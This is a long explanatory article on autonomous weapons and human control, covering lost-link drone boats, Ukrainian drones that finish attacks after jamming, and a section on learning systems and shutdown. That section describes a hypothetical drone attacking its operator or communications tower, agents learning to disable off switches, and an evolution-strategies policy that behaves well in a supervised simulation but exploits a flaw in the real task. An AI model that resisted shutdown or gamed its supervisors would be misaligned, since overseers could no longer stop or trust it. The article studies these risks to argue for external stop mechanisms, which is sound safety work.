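After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, Reuters reported. The company said it stood behind the safety of its software. GAO had found that the technologies every kind of uncrewed vehicle needs had too little money and no office responsible for them. Lost-link software is arguably one of these technologies. In late 2025 the Navy put about 200 projects from 25 offices under one executive, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*.

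The boats have since moved quickly from tests to combat. Manson writes that in the summer of 2025 the people running the programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. On 17 July 2026 a GARC took part in sinking a retired warship off Hawaii, in the Navy's first live-fire exercise with that type of drone boat. Also in 2026, US forces used three Corsairs, drone boats made by Saronic, to strike a naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). It was the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat.

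### Warheads that drift ashore

Idling is a much worse safe state for a boat that carries explosives. On 20 March 2026, an American-made AEGIR-W drone boat washed up on a beach in Ordu province, on Turkey's Black Sea coast. Navy specialists found it still operational and carrying a warhead, so they towed it about four kilometres out and blew it up. It was the fifth out-of-control drone boat on Turkish shores since September 2025, and the earlier ones were Ukrainian Maguras, according to *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey* (Yaylali, 2026).

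In May 2026 Greek fishermen found another Magura in a cave on the island of Lefkada, hundreds of miles from the Black Sea. Its engine was still running and the boat was moving in circles, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026). A lost-link routine that keeps the boat in one place could explain the circling, but so could a jammed rudder. A retired Greek admiral said that the boat was believed to have carried explosives and that its detonators were armed. The military specialists who dismantled it found detonators but no explosive charge.

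*Maritime Tension* (Dubovyk, 2026) reports that Greece protested and Ukraine apologised, blaming circumstances caused by Russian aggression. The Maritime Executive points out that a lost boat can also injure civilians and reveal secret technology to whoever finds it.

The delegates at The Hague in 1907 faced nearly the same problem with drifting mines, and required them to become harmless within an hour after their owners lost control. Under a similar rule for drone boats, a switch could permanently disconnect the detonators once the heartbeat signal had been missing for an hour. The boat could then drift or sink itself. Sinking would keep it off beaches and out of the enemy's hands, but would leave explosives on the seabed.

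The drawback is that a boat out of contact for 61 minutes could no longer attack, even if the link returned. That may be acceptable for a Ukrainian boat, which costs about $250,000. American boats can cost a few million dollars, so their owners have more reason to keep a boat afloat and recover it, but they could still disarm the warhead. Whoever finds the boat cannot tell from outside whether the switch worked, so a bomb-disposal team will have to treat it as live.

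## Strike drones in Ukraine that attack after the link is jammed

Many small strike drones in Ukraine are built to continue an attack after losing the control link, whereas a drone boat may idle and a Reaper is supposed to fly home. They carry a warhead on a one-way flight, and if the enemy jams the link, onboard software finishes the attack. Engineers call this *terminal guidance* or "last-mile" autonomy. A person still picks the target, so these drones are usually semi-autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definitions. A smaller number of drones now select targets themselves.

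### How the drone finishes the attack

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. A typical attack goes like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and finds a target on the screen.
2. The pilot marks the target, and the software stores its appearance. This is the *target lock*.
3. In each new video frame, the software looks for the best match and steers towards it.
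4. Jamming or terrain cuts the link, and the pilot's screen goes blank.
5. The drone flies on to whatever the software is tracking and explodes.

The pilot can cancel the lock or steer away until the fourth step. After that, the software only matches patterns. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes a computer that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

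Even in the second step, the software may help choose the target. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said his system had learned to recognise cars, motorcycles and other objects. If he places the marker when the drone is still two or three kilometres from a car, the software moves the marker onto the car.

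A pilot can see very little at that distance. A car 4.5 metres long and 2.5 kilometres away spans about a tenth of a degree, or about four pixels on a camera that spreads a 30-degree view over 1,280 pixels. One user quoted by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, praised the software for spotting targets a kilometre away that the user might not see at all. This is useful, but a pilot who approves a box around a four-pixel image has not checked whether the car is military. If two cars are driving close together, the software may also select the wrong one.

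### The last moment to abort

The pilot can no longer abort the attack once the link drops, which may be well before impact. Sources differ on how long the autonomous part of the flight lasts. Breaking Defense (2025) puts it at the last 100 to 1,000 metres, and United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, at the last several hundred metres. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, speaks of the last seconds in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

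These distances correspond to the following times if the drone flies at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour):

| Distance from the target when the link drops | Time during which nobody can abort | Distance a person walks in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4 seconds | 6 m |
| 500 m | 20 seconds | 28 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 seconds | 56 m |
| 2,500 m | 100 seconds | 140 m |

The last row is for a link that drops as soon as Mex places a long-range lock. In 100 seconds, a family could walk out of a house and get into the car.

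The pilot also needs time between the lock and the loss of contact:

time to abort = (distance at lock − distance at link loss) ÷ speed

If the drone locks on at 1,000 metres and jamming starts at 400 metres, the pilot has 24 seconds before the link is lost. If jamming starts at 900 metres, the pilot has only four seconds. The pilot cannot know in advance where jamming will start, so he or she has to settle any doubt about the target before the lock.

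Even with an intact link, the pilot loses the ability to abort shortly before impact. Suppose the pilot needs two seconds to notice a child and react, and the drone can accelerate sideways at twice the force of gravity. The drone then needs another 1.2 seconds to miss by 15 metres, so the child must be visible at least 3.2 seconds, or about 80 metres, before impact.

Links also fail near the target without any jamming, because the drone descends. By the range formula for lost-link drones, a pilot with an antenna two metres above flat ground loses line of sight to a drone 20 kilometres away once it drops below about 12 metres. Trees and hills make this happen sooner. A satellite link does not need line of sight to the pilot, but El HuffPost reports that the Hornet, a Ukrainian strike drone that communicates through Starlink, can lose its connection in a steep dive because its antenna no longer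 points at the satellites.

Some makers of *loitering munitions*, armed drones that circle until a target appears, advertise that the operator can cancel an attack late. AeroVironment says the operator of its American Switchblade can "wave off" the drone during the final approach and then choose the same target or another one. Israel Aerospace Industries advertises a similar function for its Harop. If a civilian appears, the operator can cancel without losing the weapon, which probably makes the decision to cancel easier. But a wave-off is a radio command, so if a jammer covers the target, the operator can't send it once the drone enters the jammed area. What the drone does then depends on how its maker programmed it to respond to lost contact.

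### How common terminal guidance is

Terminal guidance was rare in 2024. According to Breaking Defense, Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones that year, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000, or roughly 0.5%. Others may also have had it.

The technology has spread since then, though nobody seems to have published a comparable count. Pavlov and Hunder reported that by November 2025 Ukraine had rolled out dozens of such systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones. Ukraine and Russia were each producing several million drones a year, so thousands could be a small share. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. In August 2026 Zhluktenko said that many Ukrainian drones had target lock.

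Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report from January, describes Russia and Ukraine both using drones that sometimes complete the final seconds of an attack on their own.

Evidence that terminal guidance works is mostly anecdotal. Mex said that without it his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Bohdan, a pilot from another brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting system tested by his unit was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. Both may be right, since a parked tank is much easier to track than a truck driving across a rough field.

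United24 Media claims, based on data cited by the British outlet Forces News, that AI targeting makes even inexperienced operators "up to four times more effective". If "effective" means hits per drone, a fourfold gain is possible only for operators who previously hit with at most 25% of their drones. An experienced pilot in a quiet sector would gain much less.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 is a better-documented success. It destroyed or damaged as many as 41 parked aircraft, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Ukraine says that some of the drones used AI to continue after losing contact, but not how many of the hits came from those drones, so this attack also gives no hit rate for them, even against stationary targets.

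No independent study appears to have measured these drones' hit rates. Such a study would have to compare launches with and without target lock under the same jamming, and count hits on the wrong object separately. Those hits are the hardest to count because the link is down when they happen and any video stored on the drone may be destroyed with the drone.

### Drones that select their own targets

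In August 2026, the machine-vision systems in wide use still attacked only targets that an operator had chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Zhluktenko also said people kept a significant role in all the systems then deployed, especially in choosing the target. Bondar's earlier CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that such systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

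There are exceptions. Russia has used its V2U drone in combat since February 2025, and in May 2026 it began testing AI guidance on the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukraine's Saker Scout searches for infantry and 47 preset types of military equipment and can strike them, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*.

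Descriptions of the Hornet drone differ. Trench Art (2026) describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt" for Russian supply trucks up to 100 miles from the front, while El HuffPost presents the Hornet as an example of target lock, in which a person chooses the target first. The drone may have both modes, or "hunt" may loosely describe flying a route without GPS. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian brigade Khartiia has said another drone, the Bumblebee, can work with or without a pilot.

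Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, says ten Ukrainian quadcopters told to destroy everything they encountered flew towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the account from New Scientist, calls it a one-off test and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story, because he wants those rules changed and is building an autonomous battery of 64 interceptor drones. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said Ukraine was testing a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea.

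The best-documented case is a Russian attack on 6 July 2026 in the city of Zaporizhzhia. A Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that its software was meant to choose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks.

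Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, and the group of about six drones had sent no radio signals. The drones carried a small commercial Nvidia computer, and Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images and the list of target types on it because its contents were not encrypted. Nvidia confirmed what the computer was, but the rest of the account depends on Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza notes that the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

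If the account is right, the drone had no receiver, so nobody could abort the attack after launch. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so the software's choice of target did not directly cause these deaths. A pilot might have seen the building, although piloted drones crash too. People had sent the armed drone to a petrol station, so having a human choose the general target did not protect anyone.

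Jamming does not stop such a drone, so the city's residents have tried to confuse its camera by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks.

### Ways to keep the abort option

One approach is a radio link that is harder to jam. The radio can spread its signal over a wide band of frequencies or hop between them, so that the jammer has to divide its power. Distance still favours the jammer. Suppose the jammer stands beside the target and transmits as strongly as the pilot, and the radio uses a band 100 times as wide as the message needs. If the link fails when the jamming that gets through is as strong as the signal, it fails at roughly:

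distance from the jammer = distance from the pilot ÷ √100

A pilot 20 kilometres away loses contact with the drone when it is 2,000 metres from the target. At 25 metres per second, the drone flies the last 80 seconds without the pilot's control.

A second drone that relays the signal from four kilometres away moves that point to 400 metres, or 16 seconds. This is a large gain, but the unit has to fly another aircraft, which the enemy can shoot down, and its transmissions may give away its position. The pilot also needs working video to judge whether to abort. Neither method keeps the link working all the way to a target with a strong jammer.

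A fibre-optic cable can keep the pilot connected to the drone despite jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam or forge. The pilot can abort until the last few seconds, and Bohdan expected the use of such drones to grow. But the spool adds weight, its length limits the range, and the fibre can snag on trees. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, pointed out in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that the enemy can also cut the fibre. A cable makes loss of contact less likely, but the designer still has to decide what the drone does when it happens.

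Once a drone has lost every link, only limits set before launch still constrain it. These can restrict the time, the area and the type of target, and they have almost no drawback other than missed targets. An expert interviewed by UNN recommended that the operator first bring the drone to the target area and let it search only there. If a drone has to fly 200 kilometres alone, an error on the way could lead it to attack civilians or its own side.

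On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at an oil facility in Russia hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times of a theory in the Latvian military that jamming had disrupted the drones, which then locked onto the wrong facility by themselves. If so, limiting the drones to oil facilities would not have prevented the strike. Limiting them to a geographic area could have prevented it only if they could determine their position.

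Camera navigation makes an area limit harder to defeat. The software compares roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite images, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted by Euromaidan Press (2026). It will probably work less well over snow, at night or above featureless fields.

Designers could also limit what the drone does after losing contact. For example, it might continue its attack only if the pilot has already locked a target and impact is due within 20 seconds. At 25 metres per second, this limits unsupervised flight to 500 metres. If the software loses track of the target, it would not look for a new one, and the warhead would disarm. An enemy could still stop the drone by jamming it more than 500 metres from the target, but would need a stronger jammer or more of them.

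### The off switch and the last check

If a drone aborts whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it by jamming the link, and jammers are everywhere on this front. A failed attack also wastes the drone and exposes its crew to danger for no gain. A strike mission can need three to six people, according to CSIS, and pilots have become prime targets.

Horowitz calls last-mile autonomy an absolute necessity for forces that fight under heavy jamming. Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credits several innovations, including greater autonomy, with reversing recent Russian gains.

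However, the link is the operator's last way to react if the situation changes, for example if a soldier puts up his hands or an ambulance stops beside a targeted truck. International law protects people who surrender, but software trained to find soldiers will not necessarily recognise a surrender. A remote human pilot can still hesitate. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner, quoted in the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy.

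How much is lost depends on how often a pilot would really have called off the attack in those final seconds. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 70 of 100 attacks, every attack with a working link succeeds, and the software completes 80% of the others. If the drones stop on losing contact, 30 attacks succeed. If they continue, 86 do. Of the 56 extra hits, the number that a pilot would have stopped is:

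56 × 1% ≈ 0.6, if pilots would abort one attack in 100

56 × 10% ≈ 6, if they would abort one in ten

The first rate may even be too high against an armoured column in an evacuated area, and the second might be too low in a town. There seem to be no public figures on late aborts, so both sides of the argument are guessing. The same drone could reasonably have different settings for the two places, provided somebody checks the setting before launch.

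Horowitz compares these drones with radar-homing fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody supervises or recalls after launch, even if the radar stands on a school or a hospital. Armed forces have used them since the 1980s, and Horowitz thinks they are far better than the area bombing that came before. A drone with target lock looks good by that standard, because a person saw the target on video perhaps 20 seconds before impact.

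The comparison is weaker for drones that search for targets. A radar can be recognized by its signal, but a drone with a camera has to distinguish an army truck from a civilian one by its shape, perhaps under mud or netting. Scale also matters, because two countries that build millions of drones a year can repeat a small error far more often than an air force firing expensive missiles.

Horowitz also argues that commanders have a strong incentive to demand reliable weapons, since their own lives depend on them. That is true of a drone that might turn back on its own troops, but the argument is less convincing when the victims are civilians on the other side. Ukrainian officials say, for example, that Russia chose petrol stations for its tests in Zaporizhzhia.

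Kramer reports that some experts go further and argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot identify what it is about to hit. This is a good argument for software that can break off an attack, for instance when a drone's camera detects a red cross. Target lock alone does not do this, since it only makes the drone better at reaching whatever the pilot marked.

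### Britain and NATO reconsider

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said, "I always say there must be a human in the loop," but he wanted to be able to remove that person when necessary because adversaries would not care about having one. The report also described a wider debate in NATO over whether to relax such constraints. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quoted a senior American special operations officer who said troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

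Carns said his view fitted existing policy, and he may be right. British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, without specifying when that involvement must happen. A pilot who locks a target before the jamming starts is clearly involved, so terminal guidance needs no change in the policy. The dispute is about drones like the Saker Scout. A commander who sets an area, a time and a list of vehicle types might also count as involved, although nobody would see the individual target.

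NATO's principles leave similar room, calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In September 2025, 42 states argued for the stricter-sounding "meaningful human control". The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting decisions could put significant pressure on the rules for responsibility and civilian protection. International law experts told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly bans this.

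Britain's official wording has not changed. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that Britain would keep context-appropriate human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. He also backed work on a new UN instrument. But *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a review of the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems began in February 2026, and that the government that took office later that year has strengthened its commitment to military AI.

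Human involvement can also shrink even if the rules stay the same. A report on Britain's planned targeting network warns, according to UK Defence Journal, that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time may displace human judgment. A pilot who has to mark a target every few minutes has less time to look at each one before the link drops.

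## Learning systems and the incentive to avoid being switched off

In the cases so far, an enemy, a fault or a human mistake kept people from stopping a weapon. In May 2023 a US Air Force officer described another possibility, a drone whose training had led it to attack the person who could stop it.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack. The drone lost points when the operator refused an attack, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone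 That Turned On Its Operator*.

Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society added a correction to its website on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

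The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but the reasoning behind it could still be sound. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think it could have happened as Hamilton described. Scharre called it a good thought experiment. He told DefenseScoop that such surprises more often come from software following its instructions literally or finding a loophole in the scoring than from a machine with some higher understanding turning on its controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

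### Points for kills

Hamilton's imaginary drone used *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. If the operator forbids three of every ten attacks, then at one point per attack a drone that obeys scores seven, and one that stops the operator from intervening scores ten. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator makes that option score worse than obeying, but destroying the communications tower still scores ten. Trainers who penalise one loophole at a time have to think of each one before the software finds it.

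This reasoning holds even if the drone has no fear of being switched off, but it depends on how people set up the training. The simulation has to let the drone attack the operator and the tower, the software has to learn that doing so raises its score, and the score has to count kills the operator has forbidden. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible, and whether there was a separate kill switch.

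Designers could also award points only for approved attacks. The drone would then gain nothing by silencing the operator, but it could still earn more points by getting more attacks approved, for example by filming a doubtful target from the angle that makes it look most like a valid one.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the machine treat a refusal as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can take an action at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be.

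A robot that is certain an action is good can only treat a human's refusal as a mistake, but an uncertain robot can treat it as evidence that the action is bad. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision never makes the expected result worse, and it improves the expected result whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose a target has a 0.8 probability of being what it appears to be. Attacking is worth +10 if it is and −20 if it is not. Switching off is worth zero.

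Acting alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Waiting for a perfect supervisor: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Now suppose the supervisor makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the attack is good or bad:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Once e exceeds one third, waiting has no advantage, and a robot that follows this calculation would bypass the supervisor. Doing so is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

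A military supervisor may be hurried or out of contact. The table assumes that the weapon holds fire if it receives no answer:

| Supervisor | Average result of waiting (acting alone gives 4) |
|---|---|
| Never errs | 8 |
| Errs 10% of the time | 6.8 |
| Errs 10% of the time, and jamming blocks half of the requests | 3.4 |
| Approves every attack without looking | 4 |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 2 |

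Supervision adds nothing if the supervisor has no time to look, and it does harm if the supervisor guesses. The Patriot shootdowns showed how easily time pressure and misleading displays can produce errors. Even with a good supervisor, jamming can make waiting for an answer worse than acting alone. If the weapon instead attacked whenever it received no answer, the average in the jammed case would rise to 5.4, but half of its attacks would be unsupervised.

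The robot's estimate of its own uncertainty also has to be accurate. Suppose its software puts the chance of a good attack at 99%, when the true figure is still 80%. It would calculate that acting alone is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it would bypass any supervisor who errs more than about 2% of the time. With a supervisor who errs 10% of the time, this overconfidence would lower the true average from 6.8 to 4. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that cannot tell good actions from bad ones is not much use.

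### When the machine and the supervisor see different things

The original game has one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A drone with a camera has another source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide.

The game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the older or the newer of two operating systems, and only the machine knows which system the deletion code was written for. If the machine always asks before running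 the code, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs code for the older system without asking and asks only about code for the newer system, which can crash the older one, the average is 1.75.

A drone might similarly see a truck up close while its operator knows that a ceasefire has begun. Better communication between them never lowers the best achievable result. But Garber and colleagues also found that, in some cases, giving the person more information or letting the person and machine exchange a limited message meant that the machine deferred less under the best strategy. They assumed that asking the person has no downside, which is rarely true in combat.

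In the game, a machine has a reason to defer only while deferring produces better results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes follow-up work by Milli and others showing that a machine with a good model of what a fallible person wants can outperform one that simply obeys. That may be an argument for some disobedience in a household assistant. In a war, however, a commander may call off an attack because of a political decision that the weapon's scoring does not include, and the order has to work even if the software calculates that the commander is wrong.

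A large penalty for disobedience would not guarantee that a learning system obeys a stop order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that, on an ordinary scale of rewards, the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer therefore has to rank obeying the stop order above any task reward, much as a factory stop function takes priority over all other functions.

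### Interruptions that leave no trace in the learning

A machine that keeps learning can also learn the wrong thing from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and its owner then shuts it down and carries it in to protect it, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, which the owner did not intend.

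They call a learning system *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions do not change what it eventually learns. It should come to behave as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. In their scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's chosen action with another, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. The trigger can be a digitally signed message, so that strangers cannot use it.

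Whether a system has this property depends on a detail of how it learns. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard methods that keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After every step they move the estimate towards a new value:

Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose it is 0.9 and a simulated drone is one step away from an attack worth 10, but the operator makes it hold fire half the time. The drone could also spend one step disabling its radio receiver, after which nobody could interrupt it:

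| Learning method | Fly on with the receiver working | Disable the receiver first |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Sarsa | 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 |

A system using Q-learning leaves the receiver alone, because its estimate uses the best next action even when the operator has forced a different one. Sarsa's estimate includes the forced actions, so disabling the receiver looks better. Orseau and Armstrong remove this difference by changing Sarsa slightly, so that it updates its estimate using an action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. In the example, that would restore the value of flying on to 9.

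Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires the system to keep exploring every situation, so a press of the button must sometimes have no effect early in training and work more and more reliably as training goes on. That is acceptable in a simulator but not with live warheads. They also left open whether engineers could easily adapt every learning method, including those that search directly for a high-scoring policy.

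Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested one such method, *evolution strategies*, which tries many variations of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward. In a small grid world with an off switch, evolution strategies and ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and a Sarsa variant like the one above usually left it alone. So Hamilton's story is more plausible for some learning methods than for others.

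However, training methods that ignore interruptions can also fail to teach software to avoid harmful interference with its actions. In another grid world, the software could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later moves random. Software trained with the methods that led it to leave the off switch alone drank the whisky, because those methods also ignored this interference. A drone trained in this way might likewise not learn to avoid damage to its own controls.

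A third test is more worrying for anyone who certifies weapons. A supervisor ran each policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the scoring there. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behaviour arguably preferable, despite its lower score, because it exposes the flaw.

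### Moving the learner into a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose hiding the interruption from the learning software. When someone presses the button, the physical robot stops and a person can steer it remotely. Meanwhile, the software receives images and other sensor data from a virtual copy of the world, where its commands move a virtual robot. It keeps earning reward there, so it never learns to associate the button with lost reward.

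Simpler remedies can fail. Hiding the button from the robot's sensors does not help if the robot happens to lock a door and then earns more reward because nobody can reach the button. Giving the robot extra reward for being interrupted works only if the amount is almost exactly right. Too little leaves it a reason to disable the button, and too much can distort its behaviour in other ways.

Returning to the real world is also difficult, because the robot may now be far from its task and would lose reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the software. One steers the real robot without learning, while the other keeps learning in the simulation. When the real robot reaches a state that brings its highest reward so far, the learning copy takes over.

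Feeding a robot false sensor data from a virtual copy of its surroundings might work in a warehouse, which engineers can scan in advance. It suits a weapon much less well because a battlefield changes too quickly for a convincing virtual copy, and an enemy who gained access to the false sensor feed could use it too. If the highest reward comes from destroying a target, the real drone might also have to complete an attack before normal learning resumed.

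### Target recognisers and planners

Most of this does not apply to the target-recognition software in today's strike drones. The software takes in an image and produces labels, positions and confidence scores. Its training rewards correct labels, normally ends before the flight, and gives it no way to affect a radio or an operator. A drone that flies on after jamming cuts its link does so because its designers programmed it to.

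In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) warn that a weapon could ignore a recall order because it conflicts with an instruction to "defend at all costs". This could happen only if the weapon's software weighed the order against a goal. They also argue that the promised benefits of autonomous weapons depend on classifying targets. A classifier alone does not weigh orders against goals, so for weapons that rely only on one, misidentification is a much more immediate danger than resistance to a stop order.

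The risk is more realistic for a planning system that directs a group of drones. It might choose routes, assign targets and decide which drone relays the radio signal. Suppose its training score counts targets destroyed, and operators in the simulator sometimes call off attacks. Plans that send the drones behind a ridge, or use the relay drone as a decoy, would tend to score higher because fewer stop orders arrive. The planner could learn this without any concept of an operator, and an observer might see the routes as sensible use of terrain.

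Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is sceptical of general claims that AI systems will resist shutdown. He argues that these claims depend on further assumptions, such as that the machine cares little about what people want. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it but drops it when told. Thorstad is writing about catastrophes that threaten humanity's survival, and his argument is less reassuring about a planner trained only to destroy targets, which would not obey as the dog does unless its trainers taught it to. In tests reported in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), language models, which can also act as planners, obeyed most stop requests, but no model complied fully in every setting.

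### A stop outside the learned software

Given this uncertainty, the safest course is to build a shutdown mechanism that works whatever the software has learned. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls for mechanisms that force a shutdown by bypassing an AI system's reasoning core. Perez likewise argues that if designers cannot guarantee a stop from inside the system, they need external layers that work even if the system does not comply. He points out that a model's output has no effect until another program carries it out, so people can impose a stop at that step.

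On a drone, the stop could be a small circuit with its own receiver, battery and secret key, like the independent destruct receivers on test missiles. It would control the switch that supplies power to the detonator. The planner could request power, but the circuit would cut it after an authenticated stop order or when the heartbeat signal had been missing for too long. The circuit would have no connection that let the learned software change its program or time limit. Engineers can test nearly everything such a simple circuit might do, but they cannot do this for a large neural network.

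A separate shutoff circuit adds weight and cost, and a fault in it could disable a working weapon. Each drone in a group needs its own circuit, because shutting down the planner may leave the others carrying out their last orders. Cutting power to the detonator does not stop a drone from flying, so the drone may also need a separate way to land or cut its engine.

A planner could still affect the stop indirectly by choosing what the operator sees. The drone should therefore send some unprocessed video over a path the planner does not control. Although the heartbeat limit is usually vulnerable to jamming, it restricts how long a planner can keep a drone armed behind a ridge.

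The planner still needs careful training even when a separate circuit carries out stop orders. If the circuit stops attacks in the simulator and the planner loses points each time, the planner may learn to keep drones where stop orders cannot reach them. Engineers can check for this by training one copy of the planner with interruptions and another without, then comparing how long each keeps its drones out of contact.

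## Retraining the Navy's mine-hunting drones

A separate stop circuit can stay the same for years, but the learned software beside it needs regular retraining to counter drift. The US Navy has been fairly open about how it does this retraining in Project AMMO, which updates the software its underwater drones use to recognise mines.

The Navy's mine-hunting drones search the seabed, and sailors review the images. The drones are not weapons, but software that recognises a mine in a sonar image works much like software that recognises a tank in a video frame, and it loses accuracy for the same reasons.

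### Why a new seabed causes errors

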